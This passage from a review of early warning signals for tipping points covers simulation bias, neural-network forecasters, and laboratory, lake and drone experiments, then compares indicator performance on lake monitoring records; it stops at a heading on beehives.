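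Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population of n individuals in which births and deaths occurred at random, with birth rate Kn²/(n² + h²) and death rate en + a. Births fall steeply when individuals are scarce, so the population tends to die out below a certain threshold. With the values plotted in the paper (K = 500, h = 200, e = 0.5 and a = 180), the population fluctuates near 500 individuals, and the threshold is near 250. They kept these values constant, so any collapse was due to chance.

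Each simulation ran for 50,000 time units, with one observation every 50 units. In all, 266 populations collapsed. The paper gives the number of simulations as both 20,000 and 1,000, but it also reports that about 1 per cent collapsed, which fits the larger figure.

For the simulated populations that collapsed by chance, Boettiger and Hastings took a section of the record ending just before the population crossed the threshold. They measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation by the usual procedure, with a window half as long as that section, and did the same for records of equal length from a random sample of all the simulations. For both indicators, strongly positive values of τ were more common before the chance collapses than in the random sample. A second model, with two stable population sizes above zero, showed a similar bias.

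The rapid excursion leading to each collapse causes the bias by raising both indicators in the last windows. The trend may barely change if observations are too far apart to catch the excursion, or if the window is much longer than the excursion.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these signals were false alarms even though the populations did collapse. When the forecast would have been made, a collapse was still unlikely, because most populations that stray so far return. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that excursions that do return also raise the variance, so someone monitoring a stable system would see false alarms of the same kind.

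Removing the final excursion from each record would not solve the problem. Identifying the excursion requires knowing where the equilibrium lies, and if a system is approaching a fold, its equilibrium moves. The cut could then remove part of a genuine signal.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each record with a model that includes a parameter for movement towards a fold. The estimate did not differ from zero in any of the 266 collapses, so this method avoided the bias that affected variance and autocorrelation. They caution that model-based methods can still be biased in this way. The simulations show that a collection of collapses with rising indicators is weaker evidence than it appears, but they do not show that any particular historical collapse was accidental.

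An unbiased test has to select systems without regard to whether they later tipped. Replicated experiments do this because researchers can record the outcome of every copy. With historical records, an analyst could fix forecast dates in advance, compute the indicator using only data from before each date, and check whether the system tipped within a chosen period afterwards. A warning followed by recovery would then count as a false alarm.

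When collapses are rare, comparing equal numbers of collapsed and stable systems is more practical. This gives fair estimates of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate if both groups are representative and their records are similar in length and quality. The base rate has to come from another source.

### Networks trained on simulated bifurcations

Instead of choosing an indicator, researchers can train a neural network to recognise an approaching transition. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. There are too few real transitions to provide these examples, so researchers simulate them.

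The best-known network of this kind comes from *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021) by Bury, Sujith and colleagues. They generated random pairs of equations containing powers and products of two variables up to the third order, and simulated them with noise. From these simulations, the network learned to assign probabilities to four outcomes: a fold, a transcritical bifurcation, a Hopf bifurcation, or no transition. The network combines convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information along a sequence, according to *A Generative Adversarial Network for Climate Tipping Point Discovery (TIP-GAN)* (2023).

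Bury, Sujith and colleagues used ROC curves to compare a trained neural network with variance and lag-1 autocorrelation on simulated and real records from several fields. The network generally separated approaching transitions from stable conditions better than either indicator. It also indicated which type of bifurcation was coming, which a rise in variance does not. *From trends to optimized forecasts* attributes the advantage of such networks to statistical patterns that the usual indicators do not capture, and says they can also warn earlier.

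A network trained on random equations might work on data from a lake because the equations and the lake's dynamics reduce to the same few normal forms near a bifurcation. But this applies only close to a bifurcation of a type included in the training data. A network with four outcomes must spread its probability among those four even when given a record of rate-induced tipping, which is not one of them.

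The simulations without a transition matter as much as those with one. If they all have steady noise, the training set contains no stable system in which the noise grows or becomes more autocorrelated, and the network may classify such a system as near a bifurcation. *From trends to optimized forecasts* reports that these classifiers remain prone to false positives, especially outside their training set, and calls for a representative set of non-tipping examples before anyone uses the classifiers operationally.

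The base rate in the training data also affects the network's output. Suppose half the training series tip, and the network gives a new system a 90 per cent chance of tipping, or odds of 9 to 1. Even if that figure is accurate for systems like those in training, it is too high when only 1 per cent of real systems tip. The odds are then 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent.

Some networks give a probability of 1 well before the transition. According to the review, this is hard to interpret because outside conditions could still improve and prevent the collapse.

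### Caltech's forecasting method

*Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) describes a later approach, which trains a network to predict how a system will behave without showing it any transitions. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (October 2026) announced progress on deep-learning models that predict irreversible shifts in the climate and other systems.

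Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues' network, a recurrent neural operator, takes a stretch of a system's past and predicts the next stretch, while keeping a summary of what came earlier. It forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. They train it only on data from before a tipping point, because forty years of climate observations contain no tipping point to learn from.

Such a network should predict poorly once the system has tipped, since it has learned only the old behaviour. Comparing its forecast with observations would reveal this too late for a warning, so Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues check the forecast against a physical law that the system must always obey, such as conservation of mass. They predict a tipping point at the first moment when the forecast violates the law by more than a set amount.

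To choose that amount, they measure the violations in n forecasts of data from before the tipping point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed distribution of violations differs from the true one by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at any point. Allowing for this error gives a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most α, where α cannot be smaller than ε. For δ = 0.001, 100 forecasts can guarantee only a rate of about 20 per cent, while about 4,200 can guarantee 3 per cent.

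This is a stronger guarantee than variance or autocorrelation usually offers, but it applies to each forecast separately. With a false alarm rate of 7 per cent, 20 independent forecasts would have a 77 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The guarantee also requires the n forecasts to represent the conditions in which the network will operate. In a changing climate, the network might make larger errors because conditions are new, even if no tipping point is near. The guarantee does not cover sensitivity, which is the share of approaching tipping points that the network detects.

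Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested the method on several simulated systems:

- In a simplified model of atmospheric motion that changes from regular cycles to chaos, the network forecast the change 64 seconds ahead in the model's time, with almost no error. The error stayed below one second when the equations used for the check were slightly wrong.
- In a five-equation model of low cloud over the ocean, carbon dioxide rose by 10 per cent a year until the cloud cover broke up. Using only conservation of mass, the network forecast the break-up nearly two and a half years ahead in the test shown, with an error of about 10 days and α set to 0.07.
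- In simulations of air flowing past a wing at a steadily increasing angle, the network forecast a change in the wake and the later stall, when lift declines. The check required only that the air keep a constant density. A network trained on smoother flow also forecast both changes in a more turbulent one.

They also report that the method avoided false alarms when a system had no tipping point, and that traditional early warning signals were unreliable in the systems they studied. The results are encouraging, but all the data came from simulations, with only ten wing simulations at each of the two levels of turbulence. None of the tests shows how the method would perform on a short, noisy record of the real atmosphere.

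### Whether trained networks are still generic

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues say their method applies to any type of tipping point, whereas the 2021 classifier covers only certain types. Their method isn't limited to a fixed list of bifurcations, as the classifier is, because it doesn't look for bifurcations. But it needs enough data to learn how the particular system behaves, and a law to check the forecast against. Conservation of mass could be that law for phosphorus in a lake, but a financial market has no comparable law.

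Using the classifier requires less knowledge of the monitored system because it is trained on simulations. It therefore generalizes only to the extent that those simulations resemble the real system. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes attempts to extend classifiers to more systems through in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples supplied with the new record. With this method, networks trained on bifurcations have predicted rate-induced and noise-induced tipping with reasonable skill.

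*TIP-GAN* instead makes the procedure general. It trains competing networks together with a fast approximate model of the system under study, and researchers can substitute a different model to study another system. However, each new application needs a model good enough to contain the relevant tipping point.

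## Controlled experiments: microbes, plankton, a lake and drones

Researchers can push one system towards a threshold and keep a similar one away from it for comparison. They then know what caused any collapse, and the systems that survive show how often an indicator gives a false alarm. Researchers have done this with laboratory populations, whole lakes, a heated duct and small drones.

### Yeast, cyanobacteria and water fleas

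Budding yeast break down sucrose outside their cells, and most of the resulting simple sugar diffuses away to their neighbours, so a population grows well when dense but struggles when sparse. Dai and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, used this cooperation to create a fold bifurcation in the laboratory. Each day they diluted every culture by moving a small part of it into fresh medium. The degree of dilution was the control parameter, and beyond a critical value the populations could no longer regrow between transfers.

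The researchers started replicate populations at different densities to map both the stable population size and the unstable one below it. They compared populations near the critical dilution with populations at lower dilutions. Those near the critical dilution had larger and longer-lasting fluctuations in density and were more vulnerable to disturbance. These signals indicate how close a population was to the critical dilution, but they do not give a lead time in days, because the experiment compared populations kept under different conditions.

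Veraart and colleagues (2012) measured recovery directly in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*. They grew cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, under increasingly strong light. Too much light inhibits growth, but a dense culture shades itself. Above a critical light level, shading no longer protects the culture and the population collapses. They repeatedly disturbed the culture slightly and timed its recovery, using its recovery under weaker light as the baseline.

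As the culture approached the threshold, its recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels, and the autocorrelation of its small natural fluctuations rose. This is good evidence that autocorrelation can substitute for a direct recovery test, at least in a simple population under stable laboratory conditions. Veraart and colleagues suggested using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile, but did not claim to predict when the collapse would come.

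*Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) reports the clearest lead time from a laboratory population. Drake and Griffen gradually reduced the food of some populations of *Daphnia magna*, a water flea, until they died out, and kept the food of other populations constant. In the populations with declining food, four indicators showed signs of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations crossed it. The populations with constant food did not show the same pattern.

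The threshold for *Daphnia* was a transcritical bifurcation, not a fold, so the experiment supports the prediction that slowing precedes more than one type of bifurcation. It also shows why extinction may lag behind the threshold that causes it, since animals already alive can survive for a while after the population can no longer replace itself.

### Adding predators to a lake

A lake is a much harder test than a laboratory population, which has one species and a steady environment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tried to change the whole food web of Peter Lake by adding largemouth bass, which eat the small plankton-eating fish that dominated the lake at first. With fewer of these fish, larger zooplankton should become more common and eat more algae. Nearby Paul Lake, where adult bass already dominated, was the undisturbed reference under the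 same weather.

Peter Lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 in July 2009. The bass bred that year, and by late August the lake held an estimated 1,281 young bass. As these grew, they began to eat other fish. By about 18 August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of plankton-eating fish, similar zooplankton biomass and similar concentrations of chlorophyll, the algal pigment.

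Chlorophyll was the main warning variable because it responds strongly to changes in the food web and floating sensors could measure it every five minutes. The researchers also computed indicators from daily values in 28-day windows. In Peter Lake, the estimated recovery rate was close to zero from about 4 to 29 July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. Skewness was also high at times, and the fluctuations shifted towards low frequencies. In the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake, so Peter Lake's high variance during the experiment did not reflect a permanent difference between the lakes.

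The low recovery rates of July 2009 came more than 13 months before the lakes converged, but convergence marks the end of the transition, not its beginning. By July 2009 the researchers had already added most of the bass, the young bass were arriving, and the food web was reorganising. Carpenter and colleagues describe the warnings as discernible while a transition was under way. A manager who wanted to prevent the change would need to know how much earlier it had become hard to stop, which the experiment was not designed to determine.

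The short windows also make each recovery estimate imprecise. If the plankton normally recovered in five days, for example, a 28-day window would cover fewer than six return times, and the standard error would be at least about 60 per cent of the recovery rate. The comparison with Paul Lake is therefore particularly important. Random error could easily produce a few alarming values in one lake, but it is a less convincing explanation for several indicators changing together in Peter Lake and not in Paul Lake.

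It is less clear whether the lake slowed down because it was approaching a particular bifurcation. Predator and prey populations can oscillate, and chlorophyll oscillated strongly in Peter Lake during 2009 and the first half of 2010. A conservative statistical test found evidence of nonlinear dynamics in Peter Lake but not in Paul Lake. Carpenter and colleagues did not know the mechanism behind the transition, but they argue that the indicators are useful even without that knowledge. In this case, however, they had caused the transition themselves and knew from a model calibrated to the lake what signals to look for and roughly when.

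### Stopping a bloom

A later experiment, led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace, tested whether a warning could help prevent harm. According to the University of Virginia (2017), the early warning system detected an algal bloom more than two weeks in advance, and the bloom reversed after the researchers stopped adding nutrients.

Researchers enriched one lake with nutrients gradually, enriched a second continuously and left a nearby third lake unenriched. Each day, they used the new measurements to update a running statistical measure of the evidence that the first lake's indicators were departing from those of the unenriched lake. They had set the stopping conditions in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable alarm afterwards. Once the first lake met those conditions, they stopped adding nutrients to it. Algal growth there quickly declined and conditions became similar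 to those in the unenriched lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that continued to receive nutrients, according to the University of Virginia.

The continuously enriched lake suggests what would have happened without the intervention, a comparison that a manager responding to a real alarm wouldn't have. The comparison is imperfect because the lakes differed in water chemistry and biological community. With only one lake in each condition, we also can't tell how often the same rule would stop a bloom elsewhere, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

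The lake recovered quickly, so either the intervention came before a fold with strong hysteresis or the bloom was easy to reverse anyway. A lake past such a fold might have stayed green for years, as Lake Veluwe stayed turbid after its managers cut the phosphorus load. The result is still useful, because people want to avoid toxic blooms whether or not they involve a bifurcation, but it does not show that early warning can rescue a lake from a collapse that is hard to reverse.

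It also required a way to cut the nutrients almost immediately. The researchers could stop adding them, whereas a farming region would keep leaking phosphorus into its rivers. Pace said that reducing nutrients from the start would be better than relying on warnings.

In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues tested spatial indicators in another lake experiment. Spatial variance, spatial autocorrelation and a new index based on extreme values all changed as predicted before a bloom in the manipulated lake, while the unenriched reference lake showed no discernible change. This is encouraging because mixing in the water could have erased the differences between places before anyone measured them.

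### How fast to push

The researchers in all these experiments had to choose how quickly to worsen the conditions. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) uses simulations to study how that choice affects signal strength. One model represents a harvested population approaching a fold, and the other represents a population approaching a transcritical bifurcation. Clements and Ozgul ran each model 100 times at each of 11 rates of change, including zero.

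When they analysed only the last 240 time points before each collapse in the same simulations, faster change produced stronger trends in the indicators. When they used the whole record, slower change generally produced stronger trends, because it left more time to collect data.

In the fold model, a slower rise in the harvest rate leaves less of a trend to find in the last 240 time steps. Without noise, the population collapses when the harvest rate reaches about 25. If the harvest rate rises by 0.1 per step, those 240 steps cover almost the whole approach to the collapse, and the recovery rate falls from nearly 1 to 0. If the harvest rate rises by only 0.01 per step, they cover about a tenth of the approach, so the population is already close to the threshold when the analysis begins, with a recovery rate of about 0.3.

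A laboratory team can record a population from its healthy state until its collapse, but many monitoring programmes begin when a population is already in decline. In those programmes, a slow approach to a tipping point gives a weak trend, even though it leaves more time to act. Clements and Ozgul also found that, for indicators from populations under constant conditions, Kendall's τ varied much more in the short records than in the long ones, so strong trends arose by chance more often in the short records.

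The rate of change did not affect every indicator in the same way. In the transcritical model, it hardly affected the trend in standard deviation across whole records. Faster change helps only within limits, since it can also cause rate-induced tipping.

### Sound in a heated duct

Engineers can vary a machine's conditions much more precisely than ecologists can vary a lake's. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*, Gopalakrishnan, Sharma and colleagues (2016) studied air flowing through a metre-long duct that contained a hot wire mesh. Sound waves change how much heat passes from the mesh to the air. If the extra heat arrives at the right moment in each cycle, it strengthens the sound, which changes the heating further. A similar feedback can damage gas turbines and rockets.

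The control parameter was the electrical power supplied to the mesh. Above a certain power, the duct jumped from near silence to loud, regular oscillation through a Hopf bifurcation. The power had to fall well below that level before the sound stopped, so the transition had hysteresis.

In the main experiment, the researchers raised the power by 2 watts every 20 seconds. Oscillations began to grow after about 644 seconds, at 394 watts. In the data up to 640 seconds, variance rose well before the transition, but lag-1 autocorrelation fell. An analyst who required both to rise, to avoid mistaking stronger noise for slowing, would have missed the transition.

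The next experiment added noise through loudspeakers, at about ten times the strength of the background fluctuations, with no other deliberate change. Variance and autocorrelation both rose, as they did in a mathematical model of the duct with either strong or weak noise. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues conclude that autocorrelation is unreliable when the analyst has only one record, because background fluctuations can make it rise or fall.

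The type of noise may explain the difference. The model and the loudspeakers both used white noise, as the theory assumes, while the ordinary background noise came from the blower that moved the air. If the blower's fluctuations were slower than the duct's own tone, autocorrelation would have been high at the start. As the duct approached oscillation, more of the fluctuations would have been at the tone's faster frequency, so autocorrelation would have fallen even though recovery was slowing. This is only a conjecture, but it fits all four cases. If it is right, adding noise can make a warning easier to read.

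Even in the laboratory, the transition could begin at any power within about 20 watts of 380, because air temperature and the speed of sound varied. At the rate used in the experiment, a 20-watt change took 200 seconds, so someone who knew the usual threshold would still be quite unsure how much time remained.

The researchers also tested for conditional heteroskedasticity, a tendency for large random errors to follow other large ones. The cumulative number of significant tests increased before the transition in all four cases. Because all four ended in a transition, they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A sudden push started the oscillation with no warning, as theory predicts. The paper's claim that these measures can predict any transition that involves a bifurcation is therefore too strong, particularly as one of the two standard indicators moved in the opposite direction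 from the one expected in its main experiment.

### Drones with damaged propellers

The duct had no controller to keep it quiet, but many machines do have a controller, which can hide a growing problem by compensating more for it. For example, the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, repeatedly compares the drone's measured motion with its intended motion and adjusts the rotor speeds.

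A damaged propeller can turn this correction into a reinforcing feedback. The damage makes the drone vibrate, and its accelerometer picks up the vibration. The controller reacts as if the whole drone were moving and changes the rotor speeds too aggressively, which shakes the drone more. Filters can remove much of the vibration from the measurements, but they add a delay, so corrections may come too late to help. Eventually the rotor speeds oscillate violently and the drone shoots upwards out of control, which is called a flyaway.

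In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), working in Delft and Wageningen, tested whether critical slowing down could reveal a drone's approaching loss of control before it became visible. They cut pieces from the propellers of an autonomous quadrotor and flew it with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to one blade set at a time. The drone could not fly stably at 30 per cent damage. At 15 per cent it usually flew stably, but sometimes lost control during demanding manoeuvres. At 10 per cent it followed its course almost as well as an undamaged drone.

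The analysis covers 247 flights of about a minute each, some of them in wind from a large fan. Of these, 50 had no damage, 105 had 10 per cent damage and 92 had 15 per cent, counting those that ended without a crash. The researchers used the speed of each rotor as the signal because it results from the controller's commands and also moves the drone. They subtracted a moving average of three samples, or 0.006 seconds, and calculated lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds.

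Autocorrelation tended to rise with damage. For each flight, the researchers took the median autocorrelation for each of the four rotors, including the undamaged ones. The probability that a value from a damaged drone exceeded one from an undamaged drone was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage and 0.76 at 15 per cent. For 15 per cent damage to a rear rotor, it was 0.83. These probabilities are equivalent to AUCs, so 0.5 would be chance.

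The indicator therefore began to change at a third of the damage that made stable flight impossible, and before the drone's path looked abnormal. This lead is measured in damage, so the hours of flying it represents would depend on how quickly a propeller wears.

The signal at 10 per cent damage was weak, however. If the values for damaged and undamaged drones followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off for 10 per cent of the undamaged values would go off for only about 17 per cent of the values at 10 per cent damage and 39 per cent at 15 per cent damage. These figures are rough because the real distributions had different widths and long tails, but they show that a highly significant difference in averages may not reliably reveal damage in a single flight.

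A single window is even less informative. The typical shift in autocorrelation was 0.006 at 10 per cent damage and 0.027 at 15 per cent, whereas the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for 300 samples with an autocorrelation of 0.5. Taking the median over a whole flight reduces that error. Someone monitoring the drone in real time would have to wait for more data or rely on brief, much larger rises, which occurred during aggressive manoeuvres. Combining data from the rotors also diluted the signal, because most of the increase came from the damaged one.

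The p-values, below 0.001 for both levels of damage, are probably somewhat too low, because van Beers and colleagues treat the four medians from each flight as independent even though the four rotors share a frame and a controller. But leaving out flights that ended in a crash probably made the damaged drones look more stable than they were.

Wind could raise autocorrelation by about as much as moderate damage did, so the two were hard to tell apart at 10 per cent damage. At 15 per cent, the effect of damage was clear with or without wind. An operator who compared a windy flight with a calm baseline could ground a healthy drone.

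The indicator also revealed weaknesses that nobody had introduced. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than the same damage to the front rotors, probably because the battery sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. The evidence for a difference between left and right was weaker. The rear left motor ran 5 °C warmer than the others, which suggests a fault. A measure that doesn't depend on a model has an advantage here, since a designer would be unlikely to include such defects in one.

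A second drone had software that relied less on the accelerometer and more on a human pilot. It tolerated much more damage before becoming unstable and could hover with 55 per cent damage, but its autocorrelation also rose with damage. The same damage can therefore leave one drone much closer to failure than another. Van Beers and colleagues say that the method needs a reference from normal operation and cannot show how far away the threshold is. If a drone is already close to instability when it leaves the factory, a monitor that uses its first flights as the baseline may give little warning.

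### Slowing or just vibration

Shaking from the chipped propeller could also explain the drone results, since it could change the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds without any loss of stability. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiment changed the disturbances and the drone's ability to recover at the same time, so it cannot fully separate their effects.

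In a September 2026 follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues first simulated a controller that moves a cart to keep a pole balanced upright on it. They increased the force that tips the pole over while leaving the measurement noise unchanged, and ran 100 simulations at each level of force.

| Tipping force, relative to normal | Median autocorrelation | Average error in the pole's angle (radians) | Runs in which the pole fell |
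|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.0029 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.0024 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.0028 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.0103 | 0% |
| 3 | – | 0.544 | 98% |

At twice the normal force, autocorrelation had already risen, although the pole was still almost as steady as usual. Since the noise had not changed, the rise reflects a real loss of stability. But the rise was gradual, and a reading of 0.79 would mean little to someone who did not know that 0.74 was normal.

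The researchers also simulated a quadrotor that lost thrust from one rotor, without the vibration that a broken blade causes. It could hover even after losing 90 per cent of that rotor's thrust, but with an 80 per cent loss it always lost control on a figure-of-eight course. Autocorrelation during hovering rose as the loss increased, so in the simulation it could reveal the danger before the drone attempted a demanding manoeuvre.

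Real flights only partly confirmed this. The team damaged a propeller and estimated the lost thrust from how much faster the rotor had to spin. In five hovering flights at each level of damage, autocorrelation was no higher with about 14.5 per cent of the thrust missing than with none, but it was higher at 21.5 per cent. On a figure-of-eight course, autocorrelation was already higher at a 14.5 per cent loss, although the drone followed the course well. At 21.5 per cent, three of the five flights on that course crashed and the other two had flyaways.

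A hover test would therefore have missed the drone's 14.5 per cent loss. The indicator measures stability near the drone's current state, and hovering is easier to maintain than a sharp turn. Flying a demanding course reveals more, but it also increases the chance of losing the drone.

The same paper gives rules for choosing the settings, which earlier drone work had chosen partly by trial and error. The signal should be the controller's output or the response of the motors. To study fluctuations above a frequency F, measured at a rate R, the moving average should cover no more than R/(4F) samples, and the autocorrelation window should be at least eight times as long. For fluctuations above about 20 cycles a second, measured 500 times a second, this gives a moving average over 6 samples and a window of 48 samples, or about a tenth of a second.

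These rules make the method easier to repeat, but using them requires knowing roughly which frequencies matter. The short moving average removes slow changes, including those from a slow instability. Van Beers and colleagues suggest using a longer autocorrelation window if slow instability is a concern, although a reliable reading then takes longer.

### Forecasting a loss of control

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (July 2026), van Beers, Solanki and colleagues tried to predict when a drone would lose control, which a rise in autocorrelation with damage doesn't show. They defined loss of control as the moment when the drone first tilted by more than 90 degrees. Their data included 91 losses of control on four quadrotors. In 83 of these, an extremely fast spin, combined with the delay in the motors' response, caused growing oscillations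 in roll and pitch.

Their detector compares recent autocorrelations with two sets of values, one from ordinary flights and one expected at the moment of failure. If nobody has recorded a failure, the second set can be values between 0.9 and 1, since in theory autocorrelation approaches 1 at the threshold. This is useful because crash data are expensive to collect.

The researchers forecast when the drone will fail by running several detectors over different lengths of recent data. For example, one detector might use the last 300 samples and another the last 750, with the second set to respond at about the moment of failure. As the drone becomes unstable, alarming values fill the shorter window first. If they continue, the longer detector should respond about 450 samples later, which is 0.9 seconds at 500 samples a second. The researchers use a detector of intermediate length to test whether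 the drone's approach to failure is speeding up, and they shorten the predicted time if it is.

On the smallest drone, the method gave an average of about 0.44 seconds' warning. That leaves a person very little time to react, but the drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second and would have more than 1,700 chances to respond. The method correctly detected 48 of 49 losses of control and gave the alarm for the other too early, before the dangerous spin had begun. Neural networks trained on the same type of failure each gave at least six such false alarms. On a second drone, the method detected all 34 losses, whether it used data from real failures or the assumed values.

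The team then applied the detector from the second drone to eight flyaways on two others, which had different controllers and did not perform the fast spin, and it detected all eight. For one of these drones they changed the moving average and the autocorrelation window, and for both they used the drone's own ordinary flights as a baseline, although they describe this as using the method without new settings. The timing was less accurate on these drones, with an average error of about 0.7 seconds on one and 3.1 seconds on the other, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the failures used to develop the detector.

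Across the four drones, the method also flagged 5 of 31 ordinary flights. One false alarm came during oscillations that often lead to a flyaway on that drone, so it may have been a near miss. But the data contained almost three losses of control for every ordinary flight, a far higher proportion than in normal use. If one flight in 1,000 ended in loss of control and the false-alarm rate stayed at 16 per cent, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Automatically slowing the drone briefly after each alarm might still be worthwhile, but an emergency landing each time probably would not.

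The eight flyaways were the closest any of these experiments came to testing an unfamiliar failure, but the researchers still knew that the danger came through the controller and chose rotor speeds for that reason. Laboratory and lake experiments had the same advantage. The results show that recovery slows before several kinds of transition, and that dense measurements of the right variable can reveal the slowing when the experimenter knows the cause. But they do not tell us how often an analyst would succeed without knowing what was driving the system, which variable to watch or whether a threshold existed.

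## Ecological monitoring records: tests against known outcomes

At Peter Lake, researchers caused the change themselves and knew what to measure, but an analyst using an ordinary monitoring record has to work out afterwards whether and when the system tipped. Researchers have tested the indicators on several large collections of such records, mostly from lakes. The indicators performed poorly, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing what each group counted as a transition.

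### Deciding what counts as a transition

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, studied five lakes in Europe and the United States with well-documented shifts. They used what ecologists knew about each shift to choose 14 variables they expected to matter, such as water clarity, algal biomass and the abundance of particular zooplankton. They looked for a large, lasting step in each variable, and usually accepted a step only if at least two of three statistical methods gave dates for it within a year of each other. Two variables had two steps, which gave 16 records, each ending at a step.

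This design can show how often the indicators rise before a shift, but it can't give a false-alarm rate because Gsell and colleagues had no comparable records from lakes that didn't shift.

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, used a much looser definition. They collected 126 abundance records for 55 taxa, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each record and counted a turning point wherever the trend switched between rising, falling and level. They found 81 turning points in 35 of the records.

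Many of these turning points were probably not tipping points. If a seabird colony stopped growing because its food supply had stopped growing, that would count as a turning point. Burthe and colleagues argue that the test is still fair because slowing also occurs before smooth changes in models. But the systems in those models become very sensitive to their conditions, and a population can level off without doing so.

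In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plankton in nine lakes on three continents, using the strictest definition of a critical transition, meaning a jump through a fold. They required the total amount of plankton to jump over time, jump when plotted against an index of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, cluster around two separate levels, and show signs of hysteresis.

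They applied these criteria separately to the phytoplankton (algae) and zooplankton of each lake. Only four of the 18 cases passed: the zooplankton of Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona, and the phytoplankton of Lakes Kinneret and Washington. O'Brien and colleagues call their classifications a best guess, because observations alone cannot confirm the mechanism. They then divided their records of individual kinds of plankton into 44 that were approaching a critical transition and 242 that were not.

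### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gsell and colleagues tested autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in 16 records. Of the 64 trends, 36 went in the expected direction. Autocorrelation and the ratio each changed as expected in 10 records, standard deviation in 9 and skewness in 7.

At least one of the four indicators gave the expected signal in 14 of the 16 records, but 15 would be expected if each trend were an independent coin toss. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with four expected by chance. When the researchers compared the 64 trends with those in surrogate series, only three were significant at more than half of the window lengths.

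They also cut the records back a year at a time to see how early a signal would have appeared. Some appeared more than ten years before the step. In 17 cases, however, the trend already had the expected sign in the shortest record they tried, which was three years long, so it couldn't show when the danger began.

For Burthe and colleagues, a hit was a significant change in an indicator up to ten years before a turning point.

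| Indicator | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Turning points caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 90 | 64 | 20% | 15% |
| Autocorrelation | 19 | 72 | 61 | 24% | 21% |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts. The paper instead reports hits as a share of hits, false alarms and misses combined, which is 9 per cent for variance and 13 per cent for autocorrelation. Neither set of figures includes a false-alarm rate in the ROC sense, because the researchers did not count the stable periods in which an indicator correctly gave no warning.

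The 126 records cover 4,926 years, with about one turning point every 60 years. By a rough estimate, a date picked at random would have had up to a 15 per cent chance of being followed by a turning point within ten years, which is about how often the variance warnings were right. In the researchers' own test, the timing of indicators and turning points was significantly related in only two of the 35 records with turning points, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

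Burthe and colleagues may have made the indicators look worse than they are by counting a warning both when an indicator began to rise and when it stopped rising. Nearly half of the changes in variance were the ends of rises, which the theory gives little reason to treat as new warnings.

O'Brien and colleagues could measure both missed transitions and false alarms. They tested single-record indicators, indicators that combine several records from a lake, and EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognise approaching transitions. For each method, they tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles and kept the one that worked best on the lakes that tipped, so their results are closer to a best case than to what a manager would get.

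The best overall method combined several records and added new data as it arrived. It classified 71 per cent of cases correctly with yearly data and 59 per cent with monthly data. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly figure runs from 47 to 87 per cent, so the method may be no better than chance on yearly data. The usual sliding-window procedure, applied to single yearly records, classified only 29 per cent of cases correctly.

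Accuracy alone is misleading, so the table splits the results by type of error. It includes two versions of EWSNet, trained with and without rescaling the data, and one of the better combined indicators. That indicator is calculated from the combination of a lake's plankton records that has the highest autocorrelation.

| Method | Data | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
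| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Combined autocorrelation | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Combined autocorrelation | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

The unscaled network gave a warning in almost every case, while the scaled network almost never did. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not adapt the network to each lake, because they wanted to test whether it was generic. A warning from the combined indicator on yearly data would multiply the odds of a transition by about 1.5, which would rarely change a manager's decision.

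### Ten beehives

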